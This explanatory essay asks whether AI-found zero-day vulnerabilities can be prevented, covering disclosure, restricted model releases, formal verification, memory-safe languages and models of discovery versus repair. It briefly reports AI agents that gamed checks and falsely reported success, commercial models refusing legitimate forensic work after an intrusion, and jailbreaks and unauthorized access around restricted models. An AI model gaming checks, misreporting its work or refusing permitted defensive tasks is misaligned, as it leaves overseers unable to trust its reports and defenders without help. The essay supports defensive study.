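# Can zero-day vulnerabilities found by AI be prevented, or only managed?

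## What a zero-day is and what preventing one could mean

A zero-day is a security flaw in software for which no fix exists yet, usually because the people who could fix it do not know about it. The name refers to the zero days they have had to work on a fix. Attackers value these flaws because even installing every update immediately does not protect against them. Zero-days were scarce for decades, mostly because few people had the skill to find one and turn it into a working attack, but they are no longer scarce. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an AI model it would not release to the public had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

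Whether people can prevent zero-days or only manage them depends a good deal on what "prevent" means. The word covers several different things, which are easiest to distinguish by following a single flaw from beginning to end.

### The life of one flaw

In this invented example, a volunteer adds a new picture format in March 2019 to a free image-reading library that hundreds of other programs include to show pictures. Each picture file contains its own dimensions. The new code reserves memory based on those dimensions and copies the picture in without checking that it fits. Ordinary pictures cause no trouble, but a file with false dimensions makes the code write past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite whatever lies next to it. This is a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. Here, the rule is that sending someone a picture does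 not give the sender control of that person's computer.

The library's next release puts the flaw on several million machines. The flaw is now part of the latent stock, the vulnerabilities in a piece of software that no one has found yet. Strictly speaking, it is already a zero-day because no fix exists, but it does no harm until somebody notices it, which can take many years. The flaws Anthropic described in April 2026 included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

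At the end of May 2026, a security researcher runs an AI model over the image library, and the model flags the missing check. The risk now depends largely on whether anyone else has found the flaw. A criminal group, for example, may find it independently, which is called rediscovery. The group would keep the flaw secret and build an exploit, a working method of using it to gain access or control. It might need more than one exploit. Browsers, for instance, handle images inside an isolated process, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to get out of it. Several exploits used in sequence make an exploit chain. Anthropic's model built one against the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, and the chain led from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

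In the invented case, the researcher finds the flaw first, confirms it is real, and on 2 June writes privately to the library's maintainers. This is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells those who can fix the flaw, and both sides keep the details secret until a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. This period of secrecy is called the embargo. The maintainers may tell others, such as firms that ship the library in their own products, so that all the updates are ready on the same day. Each additional person who knows makes a leak slightly more likely.

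*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the industry norm for an embargo as 90 days, with a possible extension of 30. Under that norm, the embargo for the image library ends on 31 August, or 30 September at the latest. The paper traces the reasoning to an economic model by Arora and colleagues in which a coordinator sets the deadline and the software's maker decides when to ship a fix. The best deadline in that model is long enough for the maker to finish but short enough to make it hurry. Finders who want credit in the meantime can record their claim without revealing the flaw. For the flaws still awaiting a fix in April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from the text of each finding, which will let anyone check later that the text is the same.

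Usage varies on whether the flaw is still a zero-day during the embargo. Anthropic's page defines a zero-day as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and on that wording the term stops applying once the maintainers have read the researcher's message. But users still have no fix to install at that point, so the release of a fix is the more useful dividing line.

The maintainers put the corrected code into the library's public source on 6 August. On 10 August they publish a new version with a security notice and an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, but it remains unpatched on every machine that runs the old version. For a while those machines may be in more danger than before, because the fix shows where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old and new versions, a technique called diffing, and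 work back from the difference to an exploit. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, therefore begins on 6 August, when the corrected code becomes public, four days before ordinary users can install it.

The vulnerability is fixed one machine at a time. A phone that updates itself overnight is safe on 11 August. A hospital scanner, whose manufacturer tests each update before passing it on, gets the fix in November. A home router that uses the same library never gets it. Remediation is the path from a confirmed report to a fix running on users' machines, so for the router it is never complete.

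A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to build a working exploit after finding the flaw or working it out from the published fix. Landolt and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure makes up for this disadvantage only under three conditions: attackers do not already know of the flaw, the fix is ready before anyone rediscovers it, and turning a published fix into an exploit takes longer than getting the fix installed. In their view, AI makes all three harder to meet. A model that finds a flaw easily for one person can do the same for another, and the time needed to turn a fix into an exploit has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. If they are right, a 90-day embargo is riskier than it was when only a handful of human specialists were looking for the same flaws.

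### Four aims under one word

Suppose an attacker uses the flaw against the hospital scanner in September. What could have spared the hospital?

The flaw might never have existed. If the volunteer had used a memory-safe programming language, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, the false dimensions would have caused only an error message.

Preventing a zero-day could also mean that defenders find the flaw and fix it before anyone attacks. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and in 2026 fixing has lagged behind finding. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that reviewed the first months of AI flaw-finding, cites Anthropic's own count for open-source projects, which shows that by 22 May maintainers had received reports of about 530 serious flaws and fixed 75 of them.

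Prevention could also mean denying attackers the means to find a flaw. Restricted release is meant to do this by giving a model only to selected users, or only with some abilities blocked, though it leaves the flaw itself in place.

Finally, the attacker might find and use the flaw but gain very little. The scanner could be on its own network, an alarm could go off within minutes, and the hospital could restore the machine from a clean copy.

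Keeping flaws out of the code, fixing them first and denying attackers the means are all forms of prevention, because where they succeed, no attack with that flaw takes place. Limiting the damage of an attack that does take place is management. The distinction is less clear when a flaw remains in the code but other defences block the attack. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here*, points to flaws in the Linux kernel that Anthropic's model found but failed to exploit remotely because of years of hardening. It seems fairest to count this as management, since hardening is done on the assumption that some flaws will slip through, but calling it prevention would not be badly wrong.

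These aims can also conflict, because blocks that keep a model from helping attackers sometimes keep it from helping the people under attack. Aspen Digital recounts that after an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused requests for forensic analysis from Hugging Face, an AI-hosting company. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

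### The restricted models of 2026

Denying attackers the means became actual policy in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model, and limited Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, apparently over a reported way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online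 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access had been restored by 1 July. In September OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity tier of its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model earned that rating because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, on 5 November, at first only to a small group of approved customers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). On 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

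Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, but only one is on general sale. They differ partly in what they refuse to do. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) explains that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less often when a task could help both attackers and defenders. So when a model is restricted, the public often already has a very capable one behind a filter. These filters can be bypassed. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, is probably not possible at present for any developer. Its stated goal was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for the ones that work.

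### The argument that restriction only buys time

"Restricting release only buys time" is how Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from the spring of 2026, puts the disputed claim. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. However carefully people build and search software, some flaws remain in the software that people use.
2. Models comparable to the restricted ones will reach people who want to attack.
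3. Those people will find some of the remaining flaws, and use them before victims have installed a fix.
4. Therefore restriction delays such attacks and does not prevent them.

People who make the argument tend to leave out the third step, but the argument depends on it, because the remaining flaws might be ones that no available model can find or that hardening has made useless to attackers. They usually also draw a further conclusion, that societies must also rely on monitoring and resilience.

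The spread of comparable models is the least contested part. Just Security expects rival American companies to catch up and notes that Chinese ones have repeatedly done so within months, partly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. At least one group had already got into Mythos Preview without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) adds that no new model is needed, because people can get similar results from smaller and cheaper models with a better harness, the surrounding program that gives a model tools, splits up the work and checks its findings. The companies restricting their models do not dispute this. Anthropic predicted in June, as SC Media reported, that others could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months, and OpenAI's *Democratic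 governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls the present a "defender's window".

The claim that some flaws always remain is harder to assess because it can mean two things. It may mean that there will always be a usable flaw somewhere in the world's software, which is close to certain but not very informative. Or it may mean that no single program can ever be free of usable flaws, however well its makers maintain it. Only the second reading implies that the makers of a browser could never remove them all. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw doesn't show whether that reading is true. Earlier searches missed it, which we would expect if flaws never run out, but also if their number is limited and nobody had a good enough tool to find them.

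Even if every step of that argument holds, delaying the spread of a capability can permanently prevent attacks that use a particular flaw. Once a phone has the image library's fix, no later model can use that flaw against it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that access let defenders remove latent flaws before attackers used them. It also concluded that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides.

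The opposing view is that a well-maintained program has a finite number of flaws, and that defenders using the new models can now find and fix nearly all of them. Mozilla has argued this about its browser, Firefox. If so, defenders need a head start only until they have fixed the existing flaws, because developers can then check each new piece of code before it ships.

The two camps are partly talking about different software. Mogull agrees with Anthropic that these models favour defenders in the long run, but he also writes that Glasswing "does not buy us forever". He worries about decades of custom company code, industrial systems and home routers that no one will update again. Even if the maintainers of the image library removed every flaw in it, the router would still run the version from 2019.

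## How far flaws can be excluded when software is built

The argument that restriction only buys time starts from the premise that some flaws remain in software however carefully people build it. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation can be mistaken for a proof of that premise. It implies that no method can reliably tell safe programs from unsafe ones, but not that some unsafe ones will always slip through. Engineers have in fact proved that some real programs are free of whole classes of flaws.

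### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is about what programs do when they run, such as whether they ever write outside their own memory, rather than about their text, such as whether it contains the word "if". According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always report correctly whether the program has that property.

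The proof rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s to be unsolvable. The problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and reports whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program then loops forever if so and stops if not. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

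Now suppose someone had a perfect checker for memory flaws. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q. Q first simulates P running on x, in a closed-off area where P's own mistakes do no harm, and afterwards deliberately writes past the end of its memory. Q makes that bad write only if P stops. Running the checker on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, and it would do so for every P and x, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for other non-trivial properties if Q ends by running some program that has the property. (If a program that loops forever already has the property, the argument goes through for the opposite property.)

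The result assumes a checker that must handle every program, always finish and never be wrong, so it does not rule out one that may also answer "don't know". Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes tools of this kind, which compare a program with its translation into machine code. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so the tools must reject some correct translations. Because such checkers err on the side of caution, programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code until the checker accepts it, but it never accepts unsafe code.

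The makers of a browser need to judge only the program they wrote, not every possible program. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is safe, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program is safe. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from the usual axioms of mathematics, such as one that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and makes an invalid memory write if it finds one. But nobody needs to write an image reader that way, and developers who cannot explain why a piece of code is safe can usually replace it with code they can explain. If flaws are inevitable in well-maintained software, the reasons must be practical, such as the effort that proofs require or the difficulty of stating what the software should do.

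### How to prove a program safe

Formal verification means giving a computer-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. A small piece of the invented image library is enough to show the steps. The library has reserved n slots of memory for a picture, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and this function stores the value v in slot i:

```
store(i, v):
    if 0 <= i and i < n:
        slot[i] = v
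```

The specification requires that, for every i and v, the function writes nothing outside slots 0 to n − 1. The proof has two cases. If the condition on the second line is true, the function writes only to slot i, and the condition guarantees that i lies between 0 and n − 1. If the condition is false, the function writes nothing. These cases cover every input, so the function always meets the specification, even on inputs no tester would think of.

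If the programmer had typed `i <= n` by mistake, the proof would fail, because it would have to derive "i is less than n" from "i is at most n", and i might equal n. A tester who tried only i = 3 and i = −1 on a ten-slot picture would run every line of the faulty version without noticing the mistake.

A function that never writes anything would also meet this specification, though every picture would come out blank. A fuller specification would add that when i is in range, slot i ends up holding v and every other slot stays the same. Proving functional correctness means proving that a program does everything its specification describes and nothing else.

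The proof also assumes that n is the number of slots the library actually reserved. Suppose the library calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying width by height in 32-bit arithmetic. For a picture of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, the product is 2³², which is one more than the largest number that fits, so the machine gets 0. If the proof treats these numbers as ordinary integers, n is about 4.3 billion in the proof, but the machine has reserved nothing. Serious verification projects therefore reason about the arithmetic the machine actually performs. But every proof relies on some description of the machine that people have to trust.

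### Two large proofs

The best-known verified operating-system component is seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. A microkernel design keeps the kernel as small as possible and runs everything else, such as the code for disks and keyboards, as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof of functional correctness that covers the kernel's 8,700 lines of C but not its 600 lines of assembly code.

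They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification sets out what each operation should do, an executable specification adds how it should do it, and the C code is the most detailed. They then used a proof assistant, a program that helps people write a proof and checks each step, to show that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one can do. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification, and it cannot have buffer overflows, such as the one in the image library, or several other common kinds of flaw.

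The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, so Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need about six. In the proof step from the executable specification to C, they found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of these. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or created vulnerabilities.

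Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. One new system call took a day to write and just under a person-week to verify. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. The team had also designed the kernel from the start to be provable. They limited the proof to a single processor and avoided several ordinary features of C. Verifying an old program that changes every month would be much harder.

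The proofs of the seL4 kernel still rest on assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, through which an observer learns something from how long an operation takes. For some processors, the proofs no longer assume that the compiler translates the C code into machine instructions correctly, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. The seL4 project cautions that some platforms and configurations have only some of the proofs.

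The specification requires a different kind of trust, because formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* puts it. Klein and colleagues write that their proof does not make seL4 secure for any purpose. The proof means that an attacker can no longer usefully search several thousand lines of C for flaws, but can still look for them in the assumptions and the specification.

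CompCert, the other landmark, is a verified C compiler. An ordinary compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct, and CompCert's proof is meant to exclude that. According to Leroy, as of 2009 it came to 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes, provided the source never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. So CompCert will faithfully compile a program with a missing password check, and a buffer overflow in the source voids the guarantee entirely. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Verified software is therefore in use, mostly in small, critical components where failure would be serious enough to justify the work.

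### Where the bugs in verified software were

Two groups of outsiders have looked for mistakes in software that came with a proof. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Most of these would not be vulnerabilities, but a compiler bug can introduce errors into any program built with that compiler.

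CompCert was one of the 11. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the part that first reads the program, the front end, which the proof did not cover. Another two bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, and there were a handful of crashes. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle part, which rearranges code to make it faster, but they found no such bugs in CompCert despite about six years of processor time testing it. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

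Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and has to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The study found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
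| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The empty row for protocol bugs is impressive, because the group searched for more than eight months and looked for these bugs in particular, which are common even in mature unverified systems. But the bugs in the other rows matter to an attacker. One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code was a vulnerability that let a client smuggle extra commands into a request. Several others let a client or an unlucky network event crash a server. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

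Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes and advise care in generalising from 16 bugs. Still, both they and the group that studied CompCert found mistakes in the unverified code and in the descriptions on which the proofs relied, but none in the parts that the proofs covered. This is fairly good news for defenders, because the components where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, which people and AI models can examine much more thoroughly than a whole system. Their testing toolkit could also detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

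### What memory safety covers

Few programs will ever have a proof like seL4's. Memory safety is a weaker guarantee, but programmers get it for every program they write in a suitable language, without writing any proofs. In Rust, the language that has done most to replace C and C++ in systems software, the compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. If it cannot determine in advance whether an array access is in range, it adds a check that happens when the program runs. The compiler is a cautious checker of the kind that Rice's theorem permits, so it rejects some harmless programs. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as accessing hardware directly, but they must then make sure those operations are safe themselves.

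Many vulnerabilities are errors in logic, authorisation or configuration, which can occur in any programming language, even when a program reads and writes only the memory it should. A hospital portal may show a patient's record to any logged-in user who changes the number in the web address. A bank's website may allow a refund to go through twice, or an administrator may leave a database on its default password. Only a specification that covers such errors, or a person or model that finds them, will catch them.

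The best long-run evidence comes from Google's Android, whose developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages instead of rewriting existing code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. They made up 76% of all new Android vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported about two months before the end of 2025 that this share had dropped below 20% for the first time. The fall in the number matters more than the fall in the share, since a share can also shrink when other flaws multiply. Still, the share shows that more than four-fifths of the vulnerabilities in 2025 were of kinds that memory safety does not address.

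Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had many more years to search the older code. Even so, the Rust code would have to contain some 5,000 undiscovered memory-safety flaws to match that rate, which is hard to believe. Using Rust did not slow development either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

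The one known flaw was a buffer overflow in a library for reading pictures. It was in unsafe Rust, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and the developers fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have used it anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with off-limits areas, and a program that runs into one crashes.

Android's policy was based partly on the reasoning that old code in unsafe languages tends to contain far fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so most of the benefit comes from changing how people write new code. This was reasonable given what people and tools had found by then, but the decades-old flaws that AI models found in 2026 weaken the case for leaving old code alone. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that although Mozilla led the way in building and adopting Rust, it cannot stop all other work to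 rewrite decades of C++.

### What AI does to the cost

Proofs and rewrites have both been too expensive for most existing software, but by 2026 AI agents could do a good part of the work for each. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a large library for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the experts' proofs of 4,257 lemmas, the intermediate statements used to build larger proofs. The agent wrote a new proof for each lemma, and a proof assistant checked it. When a proof failed, the agent received the error and the goal it still had to prove, then tried again, up to 30 times.

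It proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries, which matter for security because they contain unsafe code that other Rust programs rely on. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections. The proof assistant rejects wrong proofs, so they are not much of a worry here.

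The model may have seen the original proofs in training, since Iris is public. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-liners, its proofs differ from the published ones. They also had the agent use Lean, another proof assistant, to prove 72 lemmas that had no existing Lean proofs. That is decent evidence against memorization, though experts had already proved the corresponding results in the original library.

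A bigger limitation is that people had written all the lemmas, so the agent in the Iris test received statements already split into pieces of a manageable size. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) divides verification into writing specifications and constructing proofs, and describes both as taking immense human effort. For seL4, 80% of the work on the first of its two proof steps went into establishing invariants, facts that must hold throughout the kernel's operation and that someone has to think of before anyone can prove them. The experiment therefore shows a large fall in the cost of proving things, but not how much cheaper it has become to verify an old C program that has no specification.

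*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents both wrote and proved correct in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Some defects survived the proofs. One piece of code derived cryptographic keys with parts in the wrong order and still passed every check that the prover required. An encoder worked for only one of the parameter sets it should have supported. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. A prover can only check code against the statements it is given, so it becomes more important that somebody reviews those statements as proofs become easier to produce.

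Translating old code into Rust requires no specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. The agents first cut each program down to a minimal version, which for the JavaScript interpreter mujs could only print text. They translated that version, then restored the features step by step, testing at every stage. Other agents checked the work, because the translating agents sometimes reported that they had finished when they had not. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost between $460 and $1,780, and needed at most 11 human interventions of about five minutes each.

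To test the effect on security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it. The memory flaws among them, including buffer overflows, were gone in the Rust version. All six translations passed every test the agents were given, but only 62% to 92% of separate tests the agents never saw. An interpreter that behaves differently in one test out of ten is not ready to replace the original, and some of the differences could be new logic flaws. Most of the translated programs also ran more slowly, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

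*ENCRUST* (2026) translates 15 programs and libraries, totalling 197,706 lines, more conservatively. It gives each function a safe inner version and a wrapper that keeps the old interface, so the rest of the program still works, and it undoes any change that fails. All the tests still passed at the end, and the programs contained far less unsafe code, though some remained. The results of the two projects are not directly comparable, because they used different programs and tests. Together they suggest that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to a first translation of a small library like the invented image reader. The main expense is now making sure that the new version does what the old one did. This conclusion does not extend to a browser, which is much larger and has a lot of C++ code, whereas these projects translated C.

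DARPA, the US defence research agency, hopes to go much further. Its *TRACTOR* programme aims to automate the translation of C into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write, and so eliminate the entire class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C programs. The work began in June 2025, according to a conference talk by Wallach (2026). Wallach shows a tiny C program that asks for a password. An overlong answer overflows into neighbouring memory, where the program records whether the password was correct. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust, which removed the overflow, but the password is still written out in the source code.

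## Mathematical models of the race between discovery and repair

Safer languages and proofs reduce how many flaws enter new code, but most software will keep gaining some while defenders remove others. Whether the total shrinks, levels off or grows depends on a few rates. Mathematical models help identify which rates matter most, although modellers have had to assume most of the numbers.

### A stock that refills

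Let N be the number of flaws in a program. Developers add *a* new flaws each month, and defenders find and fix a fraction *r* of those present, so N changes by *a* − *r*N per month. For now, finding and fixing count as one step. N stops changing when it reaches *a*/*r*. With 40 new flaws a month and 20% removed, N settles at 200, whether the program started with 1,000 flaws or none. Doubling the removal rate to 40% lowers that to 100. N never falls to zero while *a* is positive, because defenders find fewer flaws each month as fewer remain.

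Reducing *a* works just as well as increasing *r*. If checks before release stopped 95% of the new flaws, only two a month would get through, and the stock would settle at 10 instead of 200.

These levels are averages, so a well-maintained program that keeps gaining new flaws can still have none at times. Suppose new flaws arrive at random and defenders remove each one independently of the rest. The number of flaws then follows a Poisson distribution, and the program has none for a fraction e^(−*a*/*r*) of the time. With an average of 200 flaws, that fraction is effectively zero. But a small library that gains one flaw a year, with a removal rate of 40% a month, would be free of flaws about 81% of the time.

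If developers stop adding flaws, defenders can eventually fix all those that remain. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves this for attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks, but the same argument works for any finite list of flaws. The proof assumes that repairs work, that later updates do not undo them, and that each remaining flaw has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in every round. The chance that a given flaw survives *t* rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^*t*, and the chance that any of N flaws survives is at most N times that, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. For 200 flaws and a 20% monthly chance of finding each, the paper's formula guarantees at least a 95% chance that all are gone within 42 months. If developers keep adding flaws forever, defenders still fix each one eventually, but they may never reach a point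 where none remain.

Defenders can eliminate flaws much faster when each repair removes a whole family of them. Suppose each round turns up one flaw at random from a list of 200, including flaws that defenders have already fixed. Fixing all 200 one at a time takes about 1,176 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into 20 families of ten, and each repair removes a family, it takes about 72 rounds. Memory-safe languages are appealing largely because they remove whole families of flaws in this way.

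None of this guarantees that defenders find a flaw before attackers do. Majumdar and Chavan note that when defenders learn of a flaw from an incident, the repair can prevent another incident like it but not the original harm.

### Why the last flaws cost the most

It is doubtful that defenders could keep removing 20% of the remaining flaws every month, because they tend to find the easy ones first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the search gets harder. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and reached two conclusions:

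- Finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines.
- Finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each additional flaw might require doubling the number.

Both follow from a simple formula. If a random input triggers a particular flaw with probability *p*, the chance of having found it after *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This stays close to zero until *n* approaches 1/*p*, then climbs quickly towards one. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the most common flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then finds roughly one more flaw. Finding ten more flaws in the same time takes about a thousand times as many machines, and finding twenty more takes about a million times as many. So even if a program has a finite number of flaws, finding them all with that tool can take more machines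 than anyone could afford.

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google no longer finds new flaws with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. This favors defenders who search first and fix what they find. Until the fixes are out, however, an attacker with the same fuzzer and number of machines as the defender can expect to find the same flaws about as quickly.

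The result also weakens the guarantee for finite lists, because ε has to hold for the hardest flaw to find. If that flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of discovery per round, the 42 rounds become about 8.3 million.

Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling recorded times. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so more machines would be needed in practice. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed also depends on some flaws being much harder to trigger than others. If every flaw were equally easy to trigger, a modest increase in machines would be enough to find most of them.

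Most importantly for AI, the result assumes that the fuzzer doesn't change. A new method that makes every flaw a thousand times easier to find is worth about ten doublings. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes one improved method, Gondar, which combines language models with fuzzing. It found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as large-scale fuzzing and was more cost-effective, even with high model costs. Whoever gets a better tool first can collect the flaws that it makes easy to find, and anyone who gets it later has to look for the rarer ones that remain. This is a fairly strong argument for giving defenders better tools first, provided they can fix what they find.

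### When discovery outruns repair

Suppose a team receives 50 confirmed reports a week and can fix 40. The queue grows by ten a week, so 520 reports are waiting after a year. Raising capacity to 50 stops the growth but leaves the 520 waiting. Raising it to 60 clears them in another year.

Spare capacity also matters because attackers are working on the same flaws. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. With 100 new flaws per unit of time and an assumed rate of attack, attackers exploited 84 of them when defenders had the capacity to patch 10 in that time, about 6.8 when they could patch 100, and 0.29 when they could patch 200.

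A constant 50 reports a week may be too pessimistic, since nobody can keep finding flaws faster than developers add them indefinitely. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) therefore combines the refilling stock of flaws with the repair queue. In its model, each computer system in an organisation has its own stock of undiscovered flaws and its own repair capacity. AI multiplies the rate of discovery by *k*, and findings that require action join the queue. In the short run, the queue is stable if *k* times the usual flow of such findings stays below capacity. For example, a team that usually receives 20 a month and can fix 40 can cope if AI less than doubles the rate of discovery. In the long run, the average flow has to stay below average capacity, and that flow depends on how fast new flaws enter the code.

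These two conditions can give very different answers. Take a hypothetical company whose software has 1,000 undiscovered flaws and gains 30 more a month. The company finds 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month and can fix 40 a month. An AI tool then raises the discovery rate tenfold, to 20%. Reports start at 200 a month, and the backlog of unfixed flaws peaks at about 660 after 14 months, when reports have fallen to 40 a month. Reports later settle at 30 a month, which leaves at most ten fixes a month for the backlog, so it clears only after about seven years. If the company could fix 80 flaws a month, the backlog would clear in about 16 months.

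The LessWrong post *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* predicts much the same pattern for the world's software, with AI eventually favouring defence after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users slowly. The example of the invented company suggests that this pattern is plausible and that the length of the difficult period depends heavily on spare repair capacity.

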